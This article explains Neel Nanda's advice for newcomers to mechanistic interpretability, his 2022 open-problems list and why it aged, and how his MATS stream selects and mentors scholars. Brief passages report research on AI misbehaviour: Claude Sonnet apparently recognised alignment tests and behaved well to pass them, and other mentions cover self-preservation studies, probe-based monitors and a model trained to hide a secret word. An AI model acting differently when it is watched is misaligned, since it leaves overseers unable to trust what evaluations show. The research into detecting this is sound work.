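# Neel Nanda's case for entering mechanistic interpretability through short, mentored research projects

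## What do Nanda's guides tell a newcomer to do?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works using its internals, which include its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Most machine learning research looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in this field now mostly study language models, to find out why a model behaves as it does. Many of them hope this will make AI safer, for instance by detecting deception that the output alone would not reveal.

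Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His *About Me* lists a pure mathematics degree from Cambridge (2020), internships in finance, a year of trying out AI safety research, a job at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and a period of independent work. He did not do a PhD and thinks that attempting one would have hurt his career. In 2025 he told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his rise was mostly luck, because he joined a tiny field just as it began to grow.

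MATS is a funded research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, based in Berkeley and London. It pairs participants ("scholars") with mentors for about three months. Each mentor or group of mentors has a "stream", which MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes as a group of scholars and mentors with a shared research agenda. Nanda explains in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that applicants to his stream spend about twelve hours on a research problem of their choice and send in the results. The stream has about 50 alumni, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* profile.

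Nanda has published advice for beginners since 2022. His main advice in the fullest guide, dated 2 September 2025, is to learn the bare minimum as fast as possible, then learn everything else by doing research. He divides the path into three stages.

### Stage 1: the basics, in a month at most

Nanda caps the first stage at one month of full-time work, which he estimates at about 200 hours. Part-timers can spread those hours out, and anyone with a head start should move on sooner. He wants to keep newcomers from reading papers for months before writing any code, a common failure among academic types. They shouldn't expect to feel finished after the month. They will discover gaps when a project needs the missing knowledge, and by then they will know what it is for.

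Nanda's guides tell a newcomer to start with basic Python, some introductory machine learning and linear algebra, which he rates as by far the most valuable mathematics for the field. Activations are vectors, most weights are matrices, and nearly every technique is some operation on the two. A newcomer should be able to explain what a change of basis does and why it matters, or how a low-rank matrix (one that maps its inputs into a smaller space) differs from a full-rank one. A little probability, information theory, optimisation and calculus also helps, but other mathematics can be left until later.

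Next the newcomer codes a small transformer from scratch, based on OpenAI's old GPT-2 model, to learn what there is to study inside one. The transformer is the architecture behind modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The model then predicts the next token from the final vectors.

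Nanda then names four techniques as essential.

- Activation patching means running a model on two prompts, copying an activation from one run into the other, and measuring how much the output changes.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier, in effect a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, trained to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split a model's activations into many parts, only a few of them active at once, that are easier to interpret.
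- Maximum activating examples are the passages in a large dataset on which a neuron, or one part of a sparse autoencoder, is most active; the researcher reads them and looks for what they have in common.

Patching changes an activation, so it can show that the activation matters to the output. A probe that detects whether a statement is true shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

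Nanda's test is whether the newcomer can code each technique on GPT-2 Small, with as much help as necessary, and explain the core of it to a friend. For sparse autoencoders, using one that somebody else has trained is enough. Most of the practice comes from ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall, and Nanda marks which chapters to do and which to skim. The newcomer also learns one software library for working with model internals, either TransformerLens, which Nanda created and which suits models of up to about nine billion parameters, or nnsight for larger ones. He advises skimming most papers and reading at least one closely from start to finish.

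He also wants beginners to learn methods that don't involve examining a model's internals, such as varying a prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in leading models, began with these simple methods and needed no others.

### A worked exercise: making a model happier

One exercise from the first stage gives a good idea of the level. A steering vector is a vector that changes a model's behaviour when somebody adds it to the model's activations. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model such as GPT-2 Small on all 64, and records the residual stream at the middle layer. Write a(x) for the average of those activations over the tokens of prompt x. The steering vector is then

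v = mean of a(x) over the 32 happy prompts − mean of a(x) over the 32 sad prompts.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being short pieces of English. It leaves the average difference between them, which should be mostly mood, plus any accidental difference and some noise. If single prompts scatter with standard deviation σ along some coordinate, the noise in v along that coordinate has standard deviation σ × √(1/32 + 1/32), or σ/4. So 32 prompts per set are enough for a strong signal like mood, but might not be for a subtle one.

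The newcomer then has the model continue other prompts and, as it writes, replaces each activation h at that layer with h + cv, where c is a number the newcomer chooses. A second language model rates how happy the results seem, and the rating should go up.

The calculation doesn't determine c, and the useful range varies with the model, the layer and the vector, so the only way to find it is to try a series of values. The length of v depends on how far apart the two sets of prompts are at that layer, which has no fixed relation to how large a push the later layers need before the text changes. If c is too small, there is no visible effect, but if it is too large, the activations land far outside the range the later layers were trained on and the output tends to become incoherent. It helps to read the outputs as well as the ratings, since a model that repeats one cheerful word may score well.

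The newcomer needs to leave out the first token of each prompt when collecting activations. That token is usually an attention sink, meaning that the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) put weight on it when no other token is relevant, and its activation is often abnormally large. Suppose ordinary activations have length 1 and the first token's has length 100, and suppose every happy prompt has 8 tokens and every sad one has 12. Even if the first token's activation were identical in all 64 prompts, averaging over tokens would leave 100/8 − 100/12, or about 4.2 units of it, in v. That is about four times the length of an ordinary activation, so the supposed happiness vector would mostly encode the length of the prompt.

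Nanda's exercise has no control, though he explains elsewhere in the guide why one is needed. RMU is a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors credited its success to a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that a random vector did just as well because any vector that large broke the model. To check that v's effect depends on its direction, a newcomer should try a random vector of the same length. Nanda's general rule on baselines also suggests comparing steering with simply changing the prompt.

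Steering is also useful outside teaching. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda describes a case in which simple activation steering on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet worked better than more complicated methods.

### Stage 2: mini-projects

For the next two to four weeks, the newcomer does mini-projects, throwaway pieces of research that take one to five days each. Nanda splits research into four phases: finding an idea, exploring it, testing a definite hypothesis, and writing up. Mini-projects are for practising the middle two, which give a beginner the quickest feedback. Choosing good problems depends on research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth doing. This judgement comes from experience and takes far longer to develop than the skills used in the middle phases, so he tells beginners to borrow a problem, typically by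 extending a published paper.

Exploration confuses people who think they should always have a plan. By Nanda's reckoning, working out what is going on and what the plan ought to be will often take more than half of a project. What he asks for instead is speed of learning, and here the guide gets very concrete:

- After two hours without learning anything, change approach. After two or three dead ends, it is fine to take another problem.
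- Aim for a new plot every few minutes, if the experiments run fast enough.
- Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes, stop and think whether something quicker would give the same information.
- When stuck, set a five-minute timer and list things to try, or go back to the raw data and read it.

Once newcomers have a hypothesis, they need to become skeptical of it. Nanda tells them to spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, then design experiments to test those possibilities. He admits that he does not know how to teach experimental design except through experience, and suggests that newcomers study the experiments in papers they admire.

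Nanda tells newcomers to end every mini-project with a post-mortem of at least an hour on what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently next time. He warns them against growing attached to their first project, which was probably a poor choice anyway, and against switching ideas so quickly that they never learn to get unstuck.

### Stage 3: sprints and public write-ups

After three or four weeks, the projects gradually get longer. The newcomer now works in research sprints of one or two weeks, each on a single question. At the end of a sprint, they switch to a new project by default and continue only if the current one looks really promising. Nanda wants beginners to fail often without losing much time, but also to end up with something substantial. This approach allows both, because a promising project can continue for several sprints.

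The limits on fruitless work loosen a little. Nanda suggests trying another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and thinking seriously about dropping the project after two days. He cites no data for these numbers. They are one supervisor's rules of thumb, and he says there is no single correct way to learn research. The limits probably help by making beginners decide whether to change course when they would otherwise drift.

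At this stage, the newcomer also starts to practice finding ideas. Nanda suggests setting aside an hour, writing down at least twenty ideas, and scoring them. He advises anyone with a mentor to score the ideas privately before comparing scores, and to ask about the large disagreements. Newcomers can also practice on papers by reading the introduction, guessing the methods and results, and then reading on to check.

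Much of this part of the guide is about how researchers can fool themselves. Nanda advises them to show randomly chosen examples beside the striking ones, put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into their own method, remove the parts of a complicated method one at a time to see which are needed, and keep track of which results came before the hypothesis and which came after. He also uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that exciting results are more likely to be false than dull ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all findings are true, and that 5% of true findings look exciting, compared with 20% of false ones. The probability that an exciting finding is true is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

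Nanda advises turning a sprint that went well into a public blog post, a preprint, or a workshop or conference paper. He suggests building the write-up around one to three claims and drafting a summary first, then an outline, the introduction, the figures and the full text, with feedback on the outline if possible. He respects a careful negative result more than a shaky positive one. He also considers public work the best credential a newcomer can have when seeking a job, a PhD place or a mentor. He urges people to look for a mentor throughout, but he wrote most of the guide for readers who do not have one yet.

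### Language models as tutors

Nanda's advice on learning with language models applies to all three stages. As of September 2025, he thought they often outperformed novices but struggled to outperform experts, which makes them useful to the newcomers the guide is for. He recommends paying for a good model and giving it the relevant paper or source code instead of relying on what it learned in training. The newcomer then explains the idea to the model in their own words and asks for corrections, or has it set exercises.

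The main problem is flattery. Nanda suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the answer, such as a friend who has asked for brutal honesty, so that criticism becomes the agreeable response. To guard against invented facts, he suggests putting the question to two different models and having one assess the other's reply. He says a point that both make independently is probably not a hallucination. That seems a little generous, since the models were trained on much the same text and can make the same mistake.

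In tutorials, Nanda says newcomers may ask an AI model for explanations but should type the code themselves rather than copy and paste it. In research, he thinks it is a mistake not to use AI heavily for coding, though if a model wrote most of the key experiments, he would re-implement them by hand before publishing. He reports that his MATS scholars had become strikingly better within about half a year, and he credits much of that to better models. This is an impression without a comparison group, and changes in who applied or how he taught could explain some of the improvement.

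### What the earlier guides asked for

The first guide, Nanda and Smith's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, was a list for people who felt intimidated and who, they thought, wildly overestimated the skills required. Nanda dates it to 24 October 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the index of technical posts on his website. The list covers linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, a first program in the machine learning library PyTorch, and a deep understanding of transformers. In the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, the hard final exercise is to code a tiny GPT-2 and train it. The copy on Nanda's site instead offers a template with built-in tests, with a note at the top directing readers to a successor as the better place to start.

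The successor guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (25 December 2022), has no monthly timetable. Nanda asked readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals, and gave each step a test of success, such as training a small network to recognise handwritten digits or understanding 80% of a tutorial's solutions. He then offered three routes: replicate a paper and build on it (the default), work on a problem from his list of 200 open ones, or read around the field. He advised readers who felt stuck after several weeks on one route to try another for a few days.

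A month later, Nanda published a version for a weekend hackathon, *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*. He told participants to watch a video on transformers, skim a demonstration of TransformerLens, pick a problem and start.

Nanda's core advice changed little between 2022 and 2025. Both years' guides tell newcomers to learn linear algebra, build a transformer from scratch, favor coding over reading, and try to disprove their own hypotheses. In 2025 he mostly added structure and time pressure. The month is now a maximum, the mini-projects have fixed lengths, and the default after a sprint is to stop. Reading around the field was a separate route in 2022, though he wanted newcomers to code alongside it; in 2025 it is only part of stage 1. The advice to use a language model as a tutor is also essentially new, since *Concrete Steps* mentions ChatGPT only as a help with plotting code.

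Nanda's definition of the field also changed. In the weekend guide, he described it as reverse-engineering a network, like recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. By 2025 he included any attempt to understand a model through its internals, and said the dream of reducing a whole model to something a human can follow was basically doomed. For a newcomer, this means spending less time taking small networks apart completely and more time testing whether a method beats a simple alternative at a useful task.

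### Has the advice changed in 2026?

There seems to be no 2026 edition, though the index on Nanda's site cannot confirm this, because its newest entry is from July 2023 and it omits even the 2025 guide. The last dated change to that guide is a note of 1 December 2025, which links to new posts on his team's direction. In one of these, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a safety problem and uses whatever method helps to solve it. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift from fully understanding networks towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

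Some of the guide has aged. Nanda expected the section on language models to date quickly, and the models he recommended, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the best available. The list of techniques also lacks natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They released code and trained versions for popular open models, so a beginner can try the method.

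Of the four essential techniques, sparse autoencoders look the least secure. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Nanda disputes that, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most, often read by an AI agent. Linear probes and maximum activating examples are therefore still worth a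 newcomer's first month, whichever side is right about sparse autoencoders.

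## What were the lists of open problems for, and why did they go out of date?

A beginner who follows the guides soon needs a question to work on, and finding good questions is the skill that takes longest to learn. Nanda first tried to solve this by supplying the questions himself. In December 2022 he began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts mainly for people new to the field. He thought the field was young and full of easy discoveries, and he wanted to support that claim with specific problems. He picked ones that newcomers could make progress on and left out many directions he thought were valuable but too vague.

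After an introduction come nine posts, one for each area:

- very small language models
- circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) in real language models
- models trained on algorithmic tasks such as addition
- superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions
- what happens inside a model during training
- techniques and tools
- image models
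- reinforcement learning
- the features that neurons in language models respond to

Each post explains why the area matters, gives tips and resources, and then lists the problems, with stars on those that excited Nanda most. He also graded them by difficulty:

- **A:** a good beginner problem, which should take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B:** approachable for a beginner, but likely to take at least several weeks, though partial progress should come much sooner.
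- **C:** harder or less well defined, enough to fill a two-to-three-month internship, and not recommended as a first project.
- **D:** exciting, but only a rough idea that somebody would have to turn into a project.

Nanda called the grades very rough guesses, and gave some problems a range, such as B–C.

### What a beginner would do with one

Problem 6.36, marked A in the original post, is about maximum activating examples, the passages on which a neuron is most active. Nanda asks how often one can find a minimal example by cutting the passage down. He wrote little else about the problem, so the beginner has to design the experiment.

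One reasonable design starts at the token where the neuron's activation peaks. A GPT-style model uses only the current and earlier tokens, so deleting everything after the peak doesn't change the activation there. The beginner then removes text from the front. If a is the neuron's activation on the full passage and a(k) is its activation at the same token when only the last k tokens remain, the minimal example is the shortest fragment for which a(k)/a stays above some threshold, say 0.8. A neuron that responds to "cream" after "ice" should need only a couple of tokens, while the activation of one that responds to German text might fade gradually, with no clear minimum. For 200 neurons and passages of 100 tokens, this takes at most 20,000 short runs, which require little compute on a small model.

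The first token's abnormal activations can spoil this exercise as well as the steering one, because cutting from the front makes a different token first each time. Putting the same start-of-text token before every fragment removes most of the distortion. The next problem on the list, also an A, concerns a more serious error. A neuron that seems to respond to one thing in web text may respond to something quite different in Python code, so a short minimal example doesn't establish what the neuron does.

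A beginner can do all of this without knowing whether the question was worth asking. Nanda had noticed newcomers making two opposite mistakes, believing either that they needed mastery before attempting research or that getting stuck proved they were unsuited to it. A short problem from somebody else's list helps with both, because it is easier to start and failing at it is less discouraging. He told readers to be happy if a project failed and all they gained was skill.

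### Did people take the problems up?

In 2023 Jay Bailey put the problems into a spreadsheet so that readers could sort them by difficulty. He also wanted people to record what they were working on so they could find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. A browsable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has separate columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. It has 339 rows, well over the 200 in the series title. Roughly one in five is rated A for difficulty. The neurons category has the most of these, while image models and reinforcement learning have none.

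Only 12 rows, under 4%, have a name or a link to work. Five of the 12 belong to one person, who signed up for a cluster of problems on toy models of superposition within three weeks in spring 2023. The latest entry is from April 2024. With so few entries, the sheet can't have done much to bring collaborators together. It is weaker evidence of how many problems people attempted, because it includes only entries that people volunteered and the maintainer approved. People who already had a mentor and a research partner had little reason to sign up.

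Some testimony suggests that uptake was higher, and it comes from an argument about whether beginners should work on such problems at all. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* dates from before the summer 2023 cohort, when MATS still used its earlier name, and is mainly about philosophy of science. The author argues that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at it because their field has no settled paradigm and they often can't test ideas by repeated experiment as the large laboratories can. The author thinks a few months with a mentor is too short to absorb this informally, and so asks MATS for seminars.

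The complaint about interpretability is a smaller part of the letter. The author doubted that examining networks by hand made strategic sense and favoured automated and black-box methods. After another researcher commented, the author conceded that manual work still helps to ground scientific theories of neural networks. But the author argued that, if this is the purpose, researchers should choose experiments that test a theory's specific predictions and stop picking problems at random on the assumption that somebody will have to solve them all eventually.

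One commenter replied that people's projects very often came from Nanda's list and were often meant to build skill, and that people in traditional sciences spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. The letter's author answered that this assumes the listed problems are easier than experiments that test a theory. Perhaps nobody had checked that, the author said, and the two groups overlap.

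A problem can suit a beginner and also test a theory. For example, a theory of superposition predicts that a network gives its most important features dimensions of their own. One problem on Nanda's list is to find out whether GPT-2 does this for information about a token's position, and a version of it is rated B in the spreadsheet, so a beginner could practise on it. The defence of toy problems is still sound for a first project, but it doesn't justify choosing among the A and B problems without asking what an answer would show. The commenter's impression is evidence that the list mattered among MATS scholars, though nobody seems to have counted how many used it.

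### Why the list aged

On 19 July 2024, about nineteen months after the series began, Nanda added a note to the introduction saying that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He noted that it lacked sparse autoencoders, for example, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to write a second version one day.

By September 2025 he thought the field was near the end of a fad for incremental work on sparse autoencoders. He uses "fad" for a line of research that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into limitations and is then left behind. Newcomers are especially vulnerable to fads because they learn the field from papers written during them. He also named two earlier fads, each of which had gone out of date for a different reason.

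The first was interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on how a small transformer learns modular addition. Researchers had shown that such models can sometimes be understood, and Nanda doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real language models. This had been a category of his list, with seven A-rated problems under the heading for beginners.

The second was finding circuits by intervening on a model's components. A well-known example is the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Eleven rows of the spreadsheet list problems that extend the paper on that circuit. This part of the list went out of date partly because researchers did the work. In the post on techniques, Nanda counted about three well-understood circuits in real language models and suggested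 finding at least twenty varied ones before concentrating on automation. By 2025 he thought there were more than enough papers showing that circuits could be found, so a new one had to reveal something deeper. Researchers also struggled because individual attention heads and layers often had no single clear meaning, and those who had located a circuit were unsure what to do next.

Sparse autoencoders were more of a disappointment. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them, largely improving how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active parts. It was never clear what a better score on that measure meant for understanding a model. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but when it tried practical tasks, they mostly did not. Nanda still recommends the tool for exploring a phenomenon when the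 researcher doesn't know what to look for. He discourages projects that apply it to something just to see what happens.

Readers may have been better off without the second version. If Nanda had written it in July 2024, it would probably have directed beginners to research that he was calling a fad fourteen months later.

### From reverse engineering to useful tasks

Nanda's open problems changed after he changed his mind about what the field could achieve. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he had come to see interpretability as one useful tool among several. He now thinks models have some understandable structure behind their important actions, plus a very long tail of minor heuristics. A complete explanation would have to account for those heuristics, but they can be ignored for many practical purposes.

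In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda gives three reasons for his team's change of direction. Models had become capable enough that researchers could directly study new questions. Ambitious reverse engineering had made disappointing progress. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and complicated environments.

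The pragmatic approach depends on finding a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards a safety goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first and add complexity only if those fail. The Claude Sonnet case from Nanda's December 2025 talk shows why a concrete task helps. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%, so they could tell that the 0% was misleading without a full account of the model.

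Some researchers think this gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, argues that interpretability work has to compete with black-box methods that don't share its overhead, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a serious worry for the field, since a project can produce insight long before it produces a useful tool. It matters less for a beginner's first few projects, where a measurable result exposes mistakes that a persuasive story about a circuit might hide.

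### What replaced the list

The 2025 guide has seven starter projects, whereas the old series had hundreds of problems. Nanda lists the skills each project practises but doesn't grade its difficulty. Three projects involve replicating and extending a paper. One of these papers found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Testing this on another model is easy because the newcomer can reuse the original data, but finding a direction for another concept is harder. The other four projects are more open-ended. In one, the newcomer takes a model that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep a secret word and tries as many methods as possible to extract the word. The word is known, so the newcomer can check the answer.

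Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream get a longer set of suggestions. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025) links to problems that excited him at the time. He says he is open to others but will be more excited by applications that match his interests. He favours "model biology", the study of a model's high-level properties, and applied work that does something useful. He holds basic science to a higher standard.

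*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with the same title as the spreadsheet, gives a view beyond Nanda's own, though he is one of its many co-authors. Its abstract groups the problems into improving methods, applying them to particular goals, and dealing with the field's social and technical challenges. Nanda recommends it as a quick survey, but warns that opinionated researchers wrote their own sections and that readers shouldn't defer to it too much.

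In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its research priorities. They include explaining apparently misaligned behaviour, using probes to build monitors that need little compute, automating interpretability with AI agents, and comparing two versions of a model to see what training changed. The team thinks reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are especially neglected.

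One method for studying them would suit a beginner. To estimate how much a sentence in the reasoning matters, the researcher has the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compares how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose it succeeds 50 times without the sentence and 70 times with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 7 points. That is probably a real effect, though a difference of 5 points could easily be noise. The test may understate a sentence's importance, because the model can write much the same sentence again when it continues from the earlier point.

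These priorities have no grades or time estimates, and many would need to be narrowed considerably before a newcomer could start. MATS describes Nanda's summer 2026 stream as taking the same pragmatic approach and allowing black-box methods.

### Training on a list that expires

An outdated problem does little harm as a first project. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty or fads during the mini-projects, and the techniques stay useful longer than the topics. He still teaches activation patching, for instance, although he thinks just finding another circuit is no longer enough. Somebody who did problem 6.36 today would learn to record activations, spot an artefact and doubt a neat result, and could use those skills on a reasoning model.

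The longer a project takes, the more likely it is that the list will go out of date before the project ends. Suppose a list stays useful for nineteen months and people start at random times within that period. A two-week problem then has about a 2% chance of outlasting the list, compared with about 16% for a three-month one. Real lists go out of date gradually, so these figures are only a guide, but they are a reason to use a list for short exercises and to get a current researcher's opinion before committing to anything longer. Newcomers who find a problem in the browsable spreadsheet also won't see a warning there, though Nanda's introduction now has one.

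A published list also reflects its author's taste. Nanda wrote the problems, decided when they were stale and chooses scholars partly for their judgement about problems, so a change in his opinion can look like a change in the field. Anthropic's move towards practical work suggests that his shift was more than personal, but the late-2026 dispute over whether neurons were understandable all along suggests the opposite. That dispute concerns the category in which his old list had the most problems for beginners.

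## How does Nanda's MATS stream choose and train people?

Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream have to choose a research problem, which can be one he suggests. In the round due on 29 August 2025, he asked them to spend about 12 hours on the problem, and at most 20, then send him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. General learning beforehand didn't count toward the limit, so a complete beginner could spend a month on the basics first.

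MATS set this deadline earlier than those of its other streams, because Nanda trains a larger group before choosing his final scholars. The next round had the same structure, according to Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

| | Winter 2026 cohort | Summer 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applications due | 29 August 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| First decisions | 16 September | about 12 January |
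| Exploration phase (online, about 32 people) | 29 September to 31 October | 2 February to 6 March |
| Second decisions | 6 November | mid-March |
| Research phase (in person, about 8 people) | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August 2026 |

### What Nanda looks for

Nanda learns something new from an ideal application. The applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the hypothesis and evidence clearly. Nanda values clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. Applicants may submit interpretability work they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard.

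Suppose an applicant trains a probe that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a model will refuse a request. A sceptical applicant would also check how well a simple search for words like "bomb" predicts the same refusals. If the search reaches 93%, the probe adds very little, and by Nanda's criteria the applicant should say so, even though it makes the write-up less exciting.

Nanda uses a task because he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper. He thinks it simulates research fairly realistically, and he doesn't hold interviews. He has listed the backgrounds of 33 scholars from four recent cohorts. Twelve were doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates or postdocs, and seven were undergraduates. The rest included five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. He clearly admits people without research credentials, but we can't tell from the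 list whether credentials improve an applicant's chances, because he hasn't published the backgrounds of those he rejected.

MATS's own data give Nanda some support. Across five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that scores on a general coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. In the three cohorts it modelled, the information in an application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. At 25%, the correlation would be 0.5, so a scholar whose application was two standard deviations above average would on average be rated only one above. Mentors rated only the people who got in, which tends to make correlations look weaker. The results are still a good reason to distrust general coding tests, but MATS doesn't seem to have tested whether Nanda's task predicts performance any better.

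Nanda and MATS seem to pick different people. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in the general admissions process for summer 2026. MATS's central screen, in which a language model graded applicants' materials, rejected 14 of them. Eight of those 14 still made at least one stream's list of people to take, as did 5 of the 9 who passed. By comparison, streams listed only 19% of everyone who reached the last stage of the empirical track. The screen may miss talent that Nanda can see, but some or all of the listings may be his own, in which case they show only that he disagreed with the screen. MATS leaves the question open.

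### Language models in the application

Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use language models for the task, including for code and writing. He wants to know how well applicants would do research with the tools they would use in practice. He supplies a file of about 600,000 tokens of papers, tutorials and library code for them to give a model. Applicants are responsible for the quality of their work, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

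By default, MATS doesn't let applicants use a language model to write any part of its general application, though a particular test or form may allow it, as Nanda's task does. MATS monitors for violations and may disqualify people. In 2025 it required a general pre-application for every stream, so applicants to Nanda's had to keep track of which rule covered which document.

Nanda's rule is more sensible for a research task, because a ban would be hard to enforce over 12 hours at home and would test a way of working that he tells people to avoid. But a competent result is weaker evidence of the applicant's own skill if a model can write most of the code and suggest the next experiment. The applicant's own contribution is then mostly judgement about which question to ask and which results to doubt, and without an interview Nanda can't ask them to explain those choices. He gets a longer look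 at the people he admits to the exploration phase.

### The exploration phase

The first three weeks are part-time preparation. Participants decide how to divide their time between studying whatever they need, doing several-day mini-projects with each other, reading papers and attending talks. They spend the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda chooses people for the research phase largely based on how the sprint goes.

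At 40 hours a week each, a pair puts about 160 hours into the sprint, so Nanda sees far more work than he could in a 12-hour application. The sprint also tests whether somebody can work with a partner, which the research phase requires. But a strong participant may have a weak partner or choose a problem that turns out to be a dead end. In his guides, Nanda advises beginners to expect failed projects and abandon them quickly, which is harder to do when a place depends on two weeks' work. His respect for careful negative results should reduce the pressure somewhat.

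The format is older than the 2025 round. In MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe a task of about 10 hours, with a maximum of 16. Nanda admitted 30 people to the training and took 10 into the research phase. Their first three weeks included watching him do research live, lectures on core techniques, reading groups and a lot of pair programming. Since then, the task has become slightly longer, and the share of trainees who progress has fallen from a third to about a quarter. In 2023–24, 15 participants received no stipend because funds were short, while everyone in the 2025 round was due one. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 cohort lists $4,800 for participants who stop after the exploration phase and $4,200 for those who continue, plus a possible $14,400 for the research phase.

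### How much of Nanda's time does a scholar get?

The eight or so people who continue spend twelve weeks in Berkeley, working in pairs to write a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some messages on Slack. With four pairs, the meetings take

4 × 1.5 = 6 hours of his week,

and over the whole phase each pair gets

12 × 1.5 = 18 hours.

A scholar who works 40 hours a week puts in 480 hours over the phase, and meetings with Nanda take up less than 4% of that time. He can help choose a direction or point out a flaw in an experiment, but he can't supervise the daily work. He says he expects scholars to work independently, and past scholars have told him that his feedback can be blunt.

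This amount of contact isn't unusual for the programme. MATS tells scholars to expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. In the 2023–24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, the median scholar reported two hours of communication a week, which probably included messages as well as meetings. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most scholars weekly and help them plan and overcome obstacles.

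The same arithmetic helps explain why the exploration phase has so little structure. If Nanda gave 16 pairs the same hour and a half, he would spend 24 hours a week in meetings, on top of running a team at Google DeepMind. To supervise eight people closely, he must either give the roughly 24 others much less of his time, or train fewer people and base his final choice on weaker evidence.

### What does it cost applicants?

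The application is unpaid. If 100 people each spend 12 hours on the task and two on the summary, they put in 1,400 hours in total, or 35 working weeks. Nanda says he designed it to be useful whatever the outcome, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career. Applicants who enjoyed it are the most likely to write to him, but his claim that it is useful is plausible, because the task is much like the mini-projects he recommends to every beginner. It takes the least extra time for somebody who would have done a mini-project anyway, while somebody with a full-time job who isn't sure about the field has to give up a couple of weekends.

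The ordinary route into MATS can take longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on applications to other streams for the same winter 2026 cohort and getting no offer, despite a perfect score on the coding test. An applicant for autumn 2026 reported in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that they spent 35 to 40 hours, applied to nine streams and got into one. These are only two accounts, but they point to a real difference in when applicants do the work. The autumn applicant had spent about two hours before MATS made its first cut, whereas everyone who applies to Nanda does the whole task before he rejects anyone.

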